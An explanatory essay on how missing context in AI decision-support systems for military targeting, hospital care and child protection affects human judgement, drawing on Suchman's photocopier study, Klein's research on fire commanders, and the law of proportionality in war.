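# Contextual information in AI decision-support systems and its effect on human judgement

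## AI decision-support systems and the argument about missing context

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to collect, analyse or rank information, or to recommend actions, for a person who then decides. Military staffs use such systems to find targets, hospitals to identify patients whose condition may worsen, and child-protection agencies to sort reports of suspected abuse. The system's output is what it shows its user, such as a detection, a score, a ranked list, a summary or a recommended action. Context is the facts, purposes and meanings of a particular situation that change what a piece of data indicates or what someone should do. Critics argue that outputs omit much of this context, and that commanders, doctors and caseworkers who base decisions on them make worse judgements as a result. Defenders reply that people had little context before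 these systems, and that the systems give them more.

### What the systems do

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support software to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program always gives the same answer for the same input, and anyone can check the calculation. With machine learning, developers instead train a model on large amounts of past data, and the model picks up statistical patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. Users often cannot follow how the model gets from input to output, which also makes it hard to tell which facts it left out.

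Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A decision-support system displays information on a screen, and a person must act on it before it has any effect. This also distinguishes it from an automated decision, where the software's result takes effect by itself, as when a bank's fraud filter blocks a card payment. These differences can be small. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reported for the defence publisher Janes on software that connects sensor to weapon after a human operator approves a target. In trials, a soldier approved and passed on the targeting information by phone or tablet. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" for a related reason, because the person may approve the system's output without scrutiny, in which case the system has in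 effect made the decision.

They sort the systems into three types, according to whether the main job is to describe, to predict or to recommend. Typical outputs look like this:

| | Military targeting | Hospital care | Child protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe | A box around a vehicle in drone video | A mark on a scan where a tumour may be | A summary of earlier reports about a family |
| Predict | A score for how likely it is that a person belongs to an armed group | The chance that an infection will turn life-threatening within hours | The chance that a child will enter foster care within two years |
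| Recommend | A ranked list of aircraft that could carry out a strike | A drug and a dose | Advice on whether to open an investigation |

A description can be wrong about what is there. A prediction also depends on the present case resembling the past cases in the training data, and a recommendation depends on a goal that somebody chose beforehand, such as the shortest time to strike. Many products combine description, prediction and recommendation. The Israeli military's Lavender, known mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, scores people on phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of address. It then ranks them by inferred threat and flags the highest-ranked for possible lethal action. Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another. A mistake about a man is far more likely to lead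 to his death if it appears on a target list than if it appears in an intelligence summary.

### From an event to an action

Suppose a teacher notices bruises on a pupil's arm and rings a child-protection hotline. Neither the teacher nor the call-taker saw what caused them. The call-taker enters the teacher's account in a form with fixed fields for the child's age, the address, the type of allegation and the adults in the household. The form goes into a database, where software links it to earlier reports and perhaps to court or benefit records. A model computes a score from some of those fields. A caseworker sees the score on a screen, usually with much less information than the database holds, and decides whether to send an investigator, whose findings become a new record for the next score.

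A case's recorded information is everything about it in the data the system uses. The caseworker's private information is anything else she knows about the case, such as that the school reports even minor injuries, or that she met the family last year and liked them. In a military headquarters, the data comes from a camera or radio receiver instead of a form, and the model looks for trucks or launchers instead of risk factors, but the steps follow the same order.

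The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase targeting cycle for the American armed forces. The commander of the joint force first issues priorities, criteria for identifying targets, and rules on who may approve what. Staffs in the air, land and sea components then study the adversary, build a file on each candidate target and propose it. Vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind the proposal, and validation checks that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The components nominate the targets that pass for a single prioritised list, which the commander or a delegate approves. A military lawyer advises during the process. Planners match targets to weapons, units plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the results. When a target appears unexpectedly during the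 current day's operations, the staff has to go through the steps much faster.

The Maven Smart System puts much of this work on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that software could search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Its main contractor is the data-analytics company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the American command for the Middle East was running the platform on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video. The user selects it and compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can rank these options. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects through the same feeds. Large language models,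 the kind of AI behind chatbots, let analysts ask the system questions in plain English and help them work out courses of action.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the whole sequence in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that a few mouse clicks turned an object into a detection, which then moved into a workflow, to a choice of weapon, and to a strike. Analysts still have to review the labels, and commanders still have to approve the targets. Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

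AI decision-support systems appeal to militaries because they speed up work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war in 2003. Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) count over 100,000 users, twice the number in January, and credit the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The time anyone spent looking at each target cannot be calculated from this average, since many staffs work in parallel and commands keep databases of targets ahead of any operation. Maven has also spread beyond targeting and beyond the United States. The Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine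 Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and NATO (2026) declared its own version fully operational in technical terms in June.

### The argument

The critics' case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sound action in high-stakes situations depends on context.
2. The data and outputs of AI decision-support systems leave much of that context out.
3. The person who decides on an output often cannot put it back.
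4. Therefore that person's judgement is limited.

Hardly anyone disputes outright the argument's first premise, that judgement depends on context. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that "plans and orders provide the context for targeting," and a doctor who learns that a patient ran a marathon yesterday will read the same blood test differently. Theories of context differ on how much of it people can record in advance as data.

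The second premise covers two failures. Context can be missing from the data, or it can be in a database but never appear on the screen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want the American military to use these systems more widely, considered systems, not yet built, for resupplying ammunition and planning air sorties. But they concluded that the main obstacle was getting access to data, rather than writing the software, because individual units keep the data in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets of their own design. Zhou and Greipl, writing on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2024, add that conditions change in war and each side tries to deceive the other, so data from one place and time may be a poor guide to the next.

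The third premise needs the word "often" because people can sometimes check. A caseworker can ring the school, and an analyst can ask for another pass of the drone. Zhou and Greipl give several reasons why such checks fail: there is little time, the model's workings are hard to follow, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking or to miss what it does not flag. Some people are probably more prone to it than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares West Point cadets with the general public on a hypothetical target-identification task, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' training appears to make them more likely to use the help appropriately, but the paper does not claim to prove this.

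The strength of the conclusion depends on what "limited" means. If it means only that the person doesn't know everything relevant to the case, the conclusion is true but not very interesting, because it holds for every decision. Critics who want to keep a system out of use need to show that the person judges worse with it than they would have without it in the same time. The three premises do not show this, because they leave open what the person would otherwise have known. They more easily support the modest claim that people would judge better with a system that showed them more, but that is a reason to redesign the system rather than abandon it.

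"Lacking context" can mean lacking facts or lacking an understanding of what the facts mean. A hospital model with no record that the patient takes a blood thinner lacks a fact, and adding a field to the record would fix the problem. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the second kind of problem, in which a targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants as legitimate targets but miss moral factors that bear on whether to attack them. The standard example in the ethics of war is the naked soldier, an enemy whom a rifleman catches bathing. The rifleman has identified him correctly and the law permits the shot, but he may still hold his fire, and not because he has a fact that the sensor lacks. Zhou and Greipl make a similar point about law, arguing that nobody can convert the qualitative evaluations in the law of war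 into formulas or numerical values.

The line between missing information and missing human understanding is not fixed. A mother who misses three appointments looks neglectful until somebody notes that her bus line closed. A case that seemed to need human understanding then turns out to have needed one more fact. Better records may therefore fix some of the failures that critics attribute to a machine's lack of understanding, though it is hard to see how they would help in the case of the naked soldier.

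### The opposing position

Defenders of the systems argue that people often know very little without them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such software, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. This is one man's estimate, and he has a stake in the programme. But CSIS also notes that some drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan was never watched, so any context it held was in effect missing. Large staffs with rigorous procedures still made terrible mistakes, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. People who stare at screens all day "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things", Stanley said in the demonstration that DefenseScoop covered. In Lyngaas's CNN article,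 *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to America's most senior military officer, said that an AI is only as good as the data it can draw on, and that the same is true of humans. He was speaking after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had raised the question of AI's part in it.

On this view, the opposite of the second premise is true, because the systems give people context they would otherwise lack. An officer who once had to consult eight or nine separate systems can now see friendly forces, civilian populations and possible targets on one map, where, as Nadibaidze and colleagues note, blue boxes mark the no-strike zones. Software can process fifteen years of a family's file when a caseworker on a night shift has no time to read it. Even Zhou and Greipl, who are wary of these tools, list ways they could protect civilians,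 such as gathering open-source information on where civilians are, mapping how pieces of infrastructure depend on one another, and recognising the emblems that mark protected sites. However, they doubt that militaries are investing enough in the data these uses require.

People also bring their own knowledge to a decision. A caseworker who sets aside a low score because of something she saw in the family's kitchen is using private information, which may be what the model lacked. But tiredness, sympathy, prejudice and the memory of the last case that went wrong also affect her decision, and she cannot easily tell which of these influenced her. An override, meaning a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, helps only when the private information behind it improves the decision more than the accompanying error worsens it. Defenders of these systems say that it often does not,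 a claim that experiments on overrides in child protection, courts and hiring can test. If they are right, a caseworker could be correct that the model missed something real about a family, yet letting staff act on such knowledge could still make her agency's decisions worse on average.

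## What context is and why action depends on it

The premise that sound action depends on context could be a claim about missing facts, relevance or values. On the first reading, people need particular facts that nobody recorded. On the second, nobody can say in advance which facts will matter, even with every fact on record. On the third, someone who has all the relevant facts still has to decide what to do about them. An agency can deal with missing facts by collecting more data, but this may make it harder to pick out what is relevant, and it isn't obvious that more data helps with values at all.

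### Plans as resources

Much of the later writing on context goes back to Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (published as a book in 1987), Suchman (1985) attacks the view, then common in AI research, that people act by carrying out plans already in their heads. She borrows a contrast between two navigators from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. The European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. He can point to the island at any moment, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman thinks everyone, including the European, really acts like the Trukese navigator, because a plan made in advance has to leave out circumstances that nobody can foresee.

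She thinks plans help people think about an action beforehand and explain it afterwards, but don't determine what they do. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the detail because the traveller will have the terrain in front of him. Similarly, someone following a plan can look around and see what its words refer to. The comparison suggests a worry about decision-support systems, which is that an officer looking at a yellow box on a screen may have nothing to check it against except the video that produced it.

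### The photocopier study

Xerox had a commercial reason to care about this. Duguid (2013) explains in *On rereading* that a copier with many functions is hard to sell if customers can work only three or four of them and competitors' machines have the same three or four. Longer instructions overwhelmed people, so the company tried attaching a computerised "expert help system" to the copier.

The system asked the user about her original documents and the copies she wanted, then selected a plan for the job and displayed the instructions step by step. Sensors detected a few of her actions, such as opening a cover, putting paper in a tray or selecting an option on the display. After each change, the system worked backwards from the last step of the plan until it found a condition she had not yet met, and displayed the instruction for that step. It kept no record of her earlier actions.

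Suchman videotaped people using the machine for the first time, some of them in pairs so that they would talk to each other about what they were doing. She laid out each session in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, what it could detect, what it displayed, and the designer's reason for that display. The sensors picked up very little of what was obvious to anyone watching the tape, which she compared to seeing the users "through a key-hole".

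Often this was enough. One pair decided to redo a job at a smaller size while their journal was still on the glass with the cover closed. The program had no record of their first attempt, but it correctly skipped straight to the instruction to press the start button.

The same method failed them later. They wanted two-sided copies, which the machine could make only from loose pages, so they had first copied the journal page by page to make an unbound master. The two-sided copies came out in the wrong order, and they started again. They left the job description unchanged because they still thought of the task as copying a bound journal. The display therefore showed instructions for copying the journal onto loose pages again. They waited, and then one of them opened and closed part of the machine by hand. "Maybe it'll think we're done," she said. Eventually they went back and changed their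 answer to say that the document was not bound.

Another user wanted four copies of a document with several pages. She loaded only the first page, which was how earlier copiers worked, and the machine made four copies of it. "So it made four of the first?" she asked, and looked at the display, which showed only that the copies were ready. She took this as a yes and replaced page one with page two. The sensors detected paper in the tray, as before, and the instruction to remove the original stayed on the display. She expected the machine to print, but the program could not continue until the tray was empty.

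Users also read more into the display than was there. They took each new instruction as confirmation that they had done the last step correctly, and a long silence as a sign of a mistake, as they would have with a person. Suchman connects this with an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students still found coherent advice in his answers. People who make sense of an output this readily may not notice how little information about their situation went into it.

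Suchman studied one machine and picked tasks that she had seen give new users trouble, so the study cannot show how often such failures happen. Most of the failures also resulted from missing facts. A log of the earlier copying would have kept the pair with the journal from getting stuck in a loop. Suchman concedes in a footnote that a designer could easily add a test for a single page in the tray, though she expects other versions of the problem to be harder to test for. The study is therefore good evidence that a machine with too few facts will misinterpret what people are doing, but she needs a different argument to show that more facts would not be enough.

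### Why nobody can finish the list

In the 1970s the AI researchers Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed giving computers background knowledge in the form of a "script" for each kind of everyday situation, such as eating in a restaurant or going to a birthday party. A script listed the usual order of events along with the typical obstacles and errors. Suchman objects that such lists always trail off, as if the author could complete them given more time. She argues that more time would not be enough, because researchers had no rule for deciding what belonged on the list or when to stop.

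She illustrates this with an exercise Garfinkel set his students. They had to write down a short conversation on the left side of a page and, on the right, everything the speakers had understood by it. The task got harder as Garfinkel kept asking for more precision, and the students eventually gave up. Each explanation they wrote contained new things that needed explaining, so the list kept growing.

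A related difficulty is known in AI research as the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised it in 1969 as the technical question of how to describe in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the name for the broader question of how anyone can tell which of countless facts bear on a decision without checking them all. Suppose a military staff is planning to destroy a bridge, and its database holds the bridge's load limit, the colour of its railings and the day of the week. The colour doesn't matter, and neither does the day, unless traders hold a market beside the bridge on Thursdays. A staff that tried to rule out every such possibility would never finish. People manage by noticing a few things and ignoring the rest, though they sometimes ignore something that matters.

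### Context as stored facts or as something people settle

Some engineers took Suchman's criticism as a reason to add sensors. In the 1990s they began to build devices that responded to their surroundings, and they defined context with lists such as "location, identity, environment, and time". Dourish, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, argued in 2004 that this missed her point. He found four assumptions behind the engineers' work and set an alternative against each:

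| | Context as stored facts | Context as settled by the activity |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Information about a setting | The relevance of one thing to another |
| When people can define it | In advance | As the activity goes on |
| How far it varies | It is the same each time people do the activity | It is particular to each occasion |
| How it relates to the activity | It surrounds the activity and is separate from it | It arises from the activity |

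His example is two people talking about a book. They are not discussing the place where they are sitting, so it is part of the context. Then one of them remarks that the place is too public and they should move, and the place becomes the subject. Nobody could have separated subject from context before the conversation started.

Dourish considers the two views incompatible. They probably are as theories of what context is, but they differ less in practice. Even if nobody can determine in advance which facts will matter, people can still record a fact once it does. A caseworker who discovers that a closed bus line explains a mother's missed appointments can write this in the file for the next caseworker, but she can't design a form in advance with a field for every such discovery. A fact can sit in a database for years and become context only when it bears on a decision.

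### Local and tacit knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an argument against central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave an earlier account of why such facts tend to stay with the people on the scene. He thought planners overrated scientific knowledge and neglected knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamers are about to sail half-empty or which machine is standing idle. This knowledge never reaches planners because they work from statistics, which have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. Those differences may be exactly what matters for a given decision, so Hayek concluded that planners should leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". Similar details are lost when the hotline form reduces a teacher's account to a type of allegation.

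However, Hayek also thought that the man on the spot would decide badly on local knowledge alone, because he needs to know how his decision fits into the wider economy. Prices give him this information in compressed form. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal. A defender of decision-support systems could say that a risk score does something similar for a caseworker, because it condenses thousands of past cases into a number that she can combine with what she knows about the family. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the tin buyer can ignore the cause of the shortage because he should use less tin whatever the cause. The caseworker may need to send the police or arrange help with the heating bill, and she can't tell which from the score alone.

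Hayek's shipper could report his half-empty steamer if somebody asked him in time, but people cannot report some of what they know at all. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. For instance, we can pick out a familiar face from a crowd of thousands without being able to say how. A nurse who feels that a patient looks wrong, but cannot say why, has tacit knowledge of this kind, and giving her more fields to fill in will not capture it.

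### What context is not

Discussions of decision support often run context together with neighbouring ideas, and the confusion can lead people to the wrong remedy.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* describes situation awareness as a person's ability to size up a situation quickly and accurately, which soldiers already train for. Context, by contrast, is part of the situation, whether or not anyone is aware of it. If a patient ran a marathon yesterday, that is context for his blood test even if nobody on the ward knows about it.

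Common sense is general knowledge that holds across many situations, such as the fact that children bruise when they fall. Context is information about the particular situation, such as the fact that this child fell off her bicycle on Saturday. A system could have plenty of common sense and still lack that information.

Uncertainty concerns how likely an output is to be true. A vision model may be 98 per cent confident that an object is a missile launcher, and it may be right, but the launcher is an exhibit outside a military museum. The confidence figure does not reflect this, because the model did not estimate whether the launcher still worked. A doctor can also know all the relevant context about a patient and still be unsure whether a drug will help.

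Explainability concerns whether people can follow how a system gets from its input to its output. If a program calculates an aircraft's range without accounting for wind, its answer will be too high in a headwind, even if anyone can check how the program works. A clear explanation can help a user notice that wind is missing, but only if she already knows that wind matters.

### The naked soldier

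The American philosopher Michael Walzer discussed cases of the "naked soldier" in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). One comes from the poet Robert Graves, an officer in the First World War. Graves saw a German soldier through a telescopic sight, bathing behind German lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to the sergeant beside him, who shot the German.

Graves and the sergeant had the same lawful target and knew the same facts about him, including that he was in the bath. If context includes anything that changes what someone ought to do, then the bath was context for Graves. The sergeant either did not see it that way or thought it mattered less than killing an enemy.

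An engineer could add a field to a targeting system that records whether the target is bathing. A camera and a vision model could probably fill it in, and it would be worth having, because a commander who sees only the label "combatant" gets no chance to hesitate. But somebody would still have to decide what to do when the target is bathing. A rule to spare bathers might not cover a man lying in the sun, or the half-dressed soldier George Orwell declined to shoot in Spain because he was holding up his trousers as he ran. The engineer could add fields for these too, and the list would grow much as it did for Garfinkel's students. Even a complete list wouldn't settle whether to shoot, because Graves and the sergeant would have filled in every field identically, yet they acted differently.

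Training a model on the past decisions of thousands of soldiers would not settle the question either. It might predict quite accurately how often soldiers hold their fire when they see a bather, but someone would still have to choose whether the system should follow the soldiers who held their fire or those who shot.

This does not prove that the person with the rifle must make the choice. An army could make it in advance by ordering soldiers to spare men who are bathing, and armies do restrict their soldiers' fire more tightly than the law requires. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* offers a reason to leave some of the choice to the person on the scene: something important can make people stop even when they are not looking for it. An order covers only what its author thought of. But discretion also allowed the sergeant to shoot, so anyone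 who defends it on moral grounds has to accept that soldiers will use it both to spare and to kill. The paper takes no position on whether killing a naked soldier is wrong.

### Is context only more data?

The main objection to the premise is that context is just information that a system does not have yet. Vera and Simon (1993) made an early version of this objection in *Situated Action*. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had long held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols that stand for things in the world. Suchman's followers presented situated action as an alternative to this view. Vera and Simon replied that the systems said to demonstrate the alternative were themselves symbolic, and that symbolic systems can therefore respond to circumstances. They also took the situated-action school to be claiming that planning is irrelevant to everyday activity, which is stronger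 than anything Suchman says about plans. In *Situated Action*, published in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*, Clancey (1993) answered that brain processes differ in kind from the symbols that people create. That may well be true, but a caseworker has no reason to mind that software works differently from a brain if it receives every relevant fact about a family and handles it properly.

Machine learning has made the objection stronger. The copier's program failed because its designers had to decide in advance what each sensor signal would mean. Nobody has to do this for a trained model. Polanyi used face recognition as an example of knowledge that people cannot put into words, and software trained on labelled photographs now does it routinely. Large language models have learned from text much of the common sense that Schank and Abelson hoped to write down by hand. A model can sometimes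 even compensate for context that nobody recorded. If families all over one district start missing appointments in the same month, a model could learn to give each missed appointment less weight, even though the data contains nothing about buses.

A model can learn from examples what nobody can write down as a rule, so a machine may still be able to learn a skill that people cannot codify. This undercuts one argument in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. The paper holds that nobody can codify people's sensitivity to situations, and it adds in support that developers would probably have built it into their systems if they could.

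A model can still learn about something only if it left traces in the data, usually many of them. If only one family used the bus, or the line closed yesterday, the data will contain no pattern to learn. Hayek's shipper earns his living from this sort of knowledge, about circumstances that will have changed by next week. A caseworker has an advantage over software here only if she asks the mother why she didn't come, and so finds out about yesterday's closure. Software can find out only if someone has connected it to a person or a source with that information.

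The claim about missing facts therefore holds, but it has to be shown for each system separately, and a new sensor or data field may make it false. The claim about relevance holds in a weaker form than Suchman and Dourish gave it. No list drawn up in advance will contain everything that turns out to matter, but trained models depend less on such lists than the copier did, and people also overlook things. The claim about values best withstands the objection that context is only more data, since no record of what soldiers have done can establish what they should do. It also applies to the fewest cases, because when a doctor misreads a blood test or an analyst misidentifies a truck, the cause is usually a missing fact that somebody could have told them.

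## What commanders weigh, in practice and in law

A commander deciding whether to approve a strike seldom has all the facts. He has to judge which of the available facts matter and how much danger to civilians the target justifies. The US Army teaches its officers to gather facts under six headings, abbreviated METT-TC: mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops and support available, time available, and civil considerations. After filling in all six, an officer still has to work out what they mean together, and much of the information he uses to do this isn't written down.

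### What officers draw on

An American order contains the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended outcome. Army doctrine expects officers to know the intent of the commanders one and two levels above them, so that they can depart from a plan that no longer serves its purpose. For example, a captain might have orders to hold a bridge until a supply convoy has crossed. If he learns that the convoy has taken another road, he should probably give up the bridge, even though his orders have not changed. Software that ranks his options by how long each would hold the bridge will rank staying above leaving.

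The political purpose of a war can also change the value of a target. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses more tightly than the law of war did, because he thought the coalition could win every fight and still lose the war if it alienated the population. A gunman on the roof of a house might therefore have been a good target in June but not in August.

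Other context is local. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or taking his turn to water his field, and an officer who has spent a year in the district may know which nights the farmers irrigate. NATO staffs grade sources from A to F for reliability and reports from 1 to 6 for credibility. A system can store both grades, but neither grade shows that a usually reliable informant is in a land dispute with the man he has just named. The commander also has to consider his own soldiers, who may have been awake for two days, and what has happened in the area before. If a strike killed a family there last spring, the neighbours may have stopped warning patrols about roadside bombs.

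Staffs could write down most of this knowledge but often don't, partly because experienced officers seem to use it without ever listing it.

### How experienced commanders decide

In the 1980s the US Army funded the psychologist Gary Klein to study how people make decisions under time pressure, and he began with firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fire commanders, who had 23 years of experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have done something else. Commanders showed signs of comparing options at fewer than 12 per cent of these points. At over 80 per cent, they had recognised the kind of situation and done what usually works.

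Klein called his account of this the recognition-primed decision model. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, such as a fire in a back kitchen. Recognising the type gives him a realistic goal, cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next and a usual response. If events contradict the expectation, he stops and works out what he is dealing with. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The flames did not die down, the living room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the fire was in a basement he hadn't known about.

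If the situation still looks familiar, the commander imagines carrying out the usual response. He acts on it if it works, adjusts it if he finds a problem, and moves to the next most obvious response if he can't fix the problem. He never compares two options side by side. Klein describes a rescue commander who had to lift a semi-conscious woman off the supports of a road sign beneath an overpass. He imagined using a harness and then a strap, but rejected both because his crew could not fasten them safely. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters wear on ladders, pictured each step, found no problem and gave the order. He had not considered the woman's size. The belt was too big for her and she slid out of it, luckily into the arms of a colleague below.

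These studies depend on what people remembered afterwards, and people may forget options they considered only briefly. The studies also show how commanders decide, but not how well. Klein's group later found the same pattern among officers on American naval cruisers, but much less of it among trainee tank platoon leaders, who had less experience to help them recognise situations.

If the model is right, a detection on a screen doesn't fit well with how a commander reasons. An officer who starts from a box labelled "launcher" gets the recognition without the cues that would have led him to it. He may also have no expectation about what the crew should do next, so he is less likely to notice when they do something that launcher crews never do. Watching the video himself, if he has time, would restore some of these cues and expectations.

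Klein's work seems to favour trusting the experienced officer's intuition. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his research on errors of judgement, had long been sceptical of such intuition, and the two men spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain stable connections between the cues a person can notice and what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. They warned that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right. Firefighters generally meet both conditions, while people who pick shares or forecast political events years ahead do not. Kahneman and Klein considered warfare, like poker, uncertain but regular enough for people to learn to make better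 moves.

An infantry officer who has led a hundred patrols has had plenty of feedback on where ambushes happen. A commander who approves air strikes from a headquarters may never learn how many civilians were in a building, so twenty years of service could make him more confident in his estimates without making them more accurate. A tested model's estimate of how many civilians are present might well deserve more trust than his.

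### Three rules and a standard

The main treaty on attacks is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A bridge can therefore stop being a lawful target once the army that was using it has gone.

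Under the rule on precautions, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians. Before an attack they must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

Proportionality applies to the harm that remains. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive".

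The rule concerns what the attacker expected, so courts judge him on what he could have known beforehand. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops destroy the houses of northern Norway as they retreated, because he believed Soviet forces were close behind. They were not, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge in 1948 because the danger had looked real to him at the time. Today an honest belief would also have to be reasonable. In the Galić case of 2003, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Lawyers call this the standard of the reasonable commander. A committee advising the same tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign thought the standard should be a commander's because a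 human-rights lawyer and an experienced combat officer would probably weigh civilian injuries against military advantage differently.

Decision-support systems make it harder to decide what information was "reasonably available" to a commander. Suppose a note that a building has become a clinic sits in one of Maven's data sources but never appears on the commander's screen. A court might say that he did not have the information, or that he could have found it with one search. Better search tools weaken his excuse, so these systems could raise the standard the law holds commanders to. Lawyers assessing the strike on the school in Minab likewise have to ask what the staff could have found out beforehand.

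### A launcher beside a bakery

Imagine that a brigade's drone finds a rocket launcher in the yard of a tyre workshop at five in the afternoon. There is a bakery across the street and a block of flats behind it. The staff can count some of what the commander needs, but not all of it:

| Question | What the staff can count | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a working launcher? | The vision model's confidence, and the rockets fired from this area yesterday | Whether the enemy left a decoy for the drone to find |
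| Who would be hurt? | People in the street, the distance to the flats and the blast radius | Whether this is an ordinary day |
| Could the attack wait? | The hours until dark, and how long earlier launchers stayed in one place | Whether the brigade can bear another night of rockets |
| What would it gain? | The launcher's range, and how many others the enemy has | How much it matters to the division's river crossing on Sunday |
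| Would the harm be excessive? | Nothing directly | The whole question |

Some of these judgements are only predictions, and a model with enough examples could help with them. Others depend on a fact that nobody has passed on. During Ramadan, for example, anyone who knows the town could say that a queue will form outside the bakery before sunset, so a table of average population density for a weekday afternoon will give too low a number.

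Suppose the staff, having allowed for the queue, estimates that a strike now would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and would kill three civilians on average. At three in the morning the street would be empty, and a strike would have the same chance of success but kill one civilian on average. However, there is an even chance that the crew will have driven away by then. Waiting therefore gives a 45 per cent chance of destroying the launcher, with 0.5 expected deaths. Striking now adds 45 percentage points to the chance of success and 2.5 expected deaths. Dividing 2.5 by 0.45 gives about 5.6, so striking now is better only if destroying the launcher is worth more than about 5.6 civilian lives.

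The commander can use the arithmetic to work out what he would have to believe in order to strike now, but not whether to believe it. The figure would also have to change with the river crossing, since a launcher that threatens a thousand soldiers on a pontoon bridge matters more than one the enemy is about to withdraw. An army could fix an exchange rate in advance, but whoever chose it wouldn't have known about this launcher or this town.

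### Dorsey's argument

Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that armed forces have been moving towards such exchange rates for decades and that AI will take them further. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Proportionality calls for a qualitative judgement in each case, and no formula can make it.
2. Since the Vietnam War, the American military and its allies have increasingly put that judgement into numbers.
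3. AI decision-support systems extend this practice and make it faster.
4. Commanders who work from such numbers stop weighing the case for themselves, and eventually become less able to.
5. Commanders may therefore make decisions that look justified because an algorithm supports them but that break the law, and armed forces may come to regard more civilian harm as normal.

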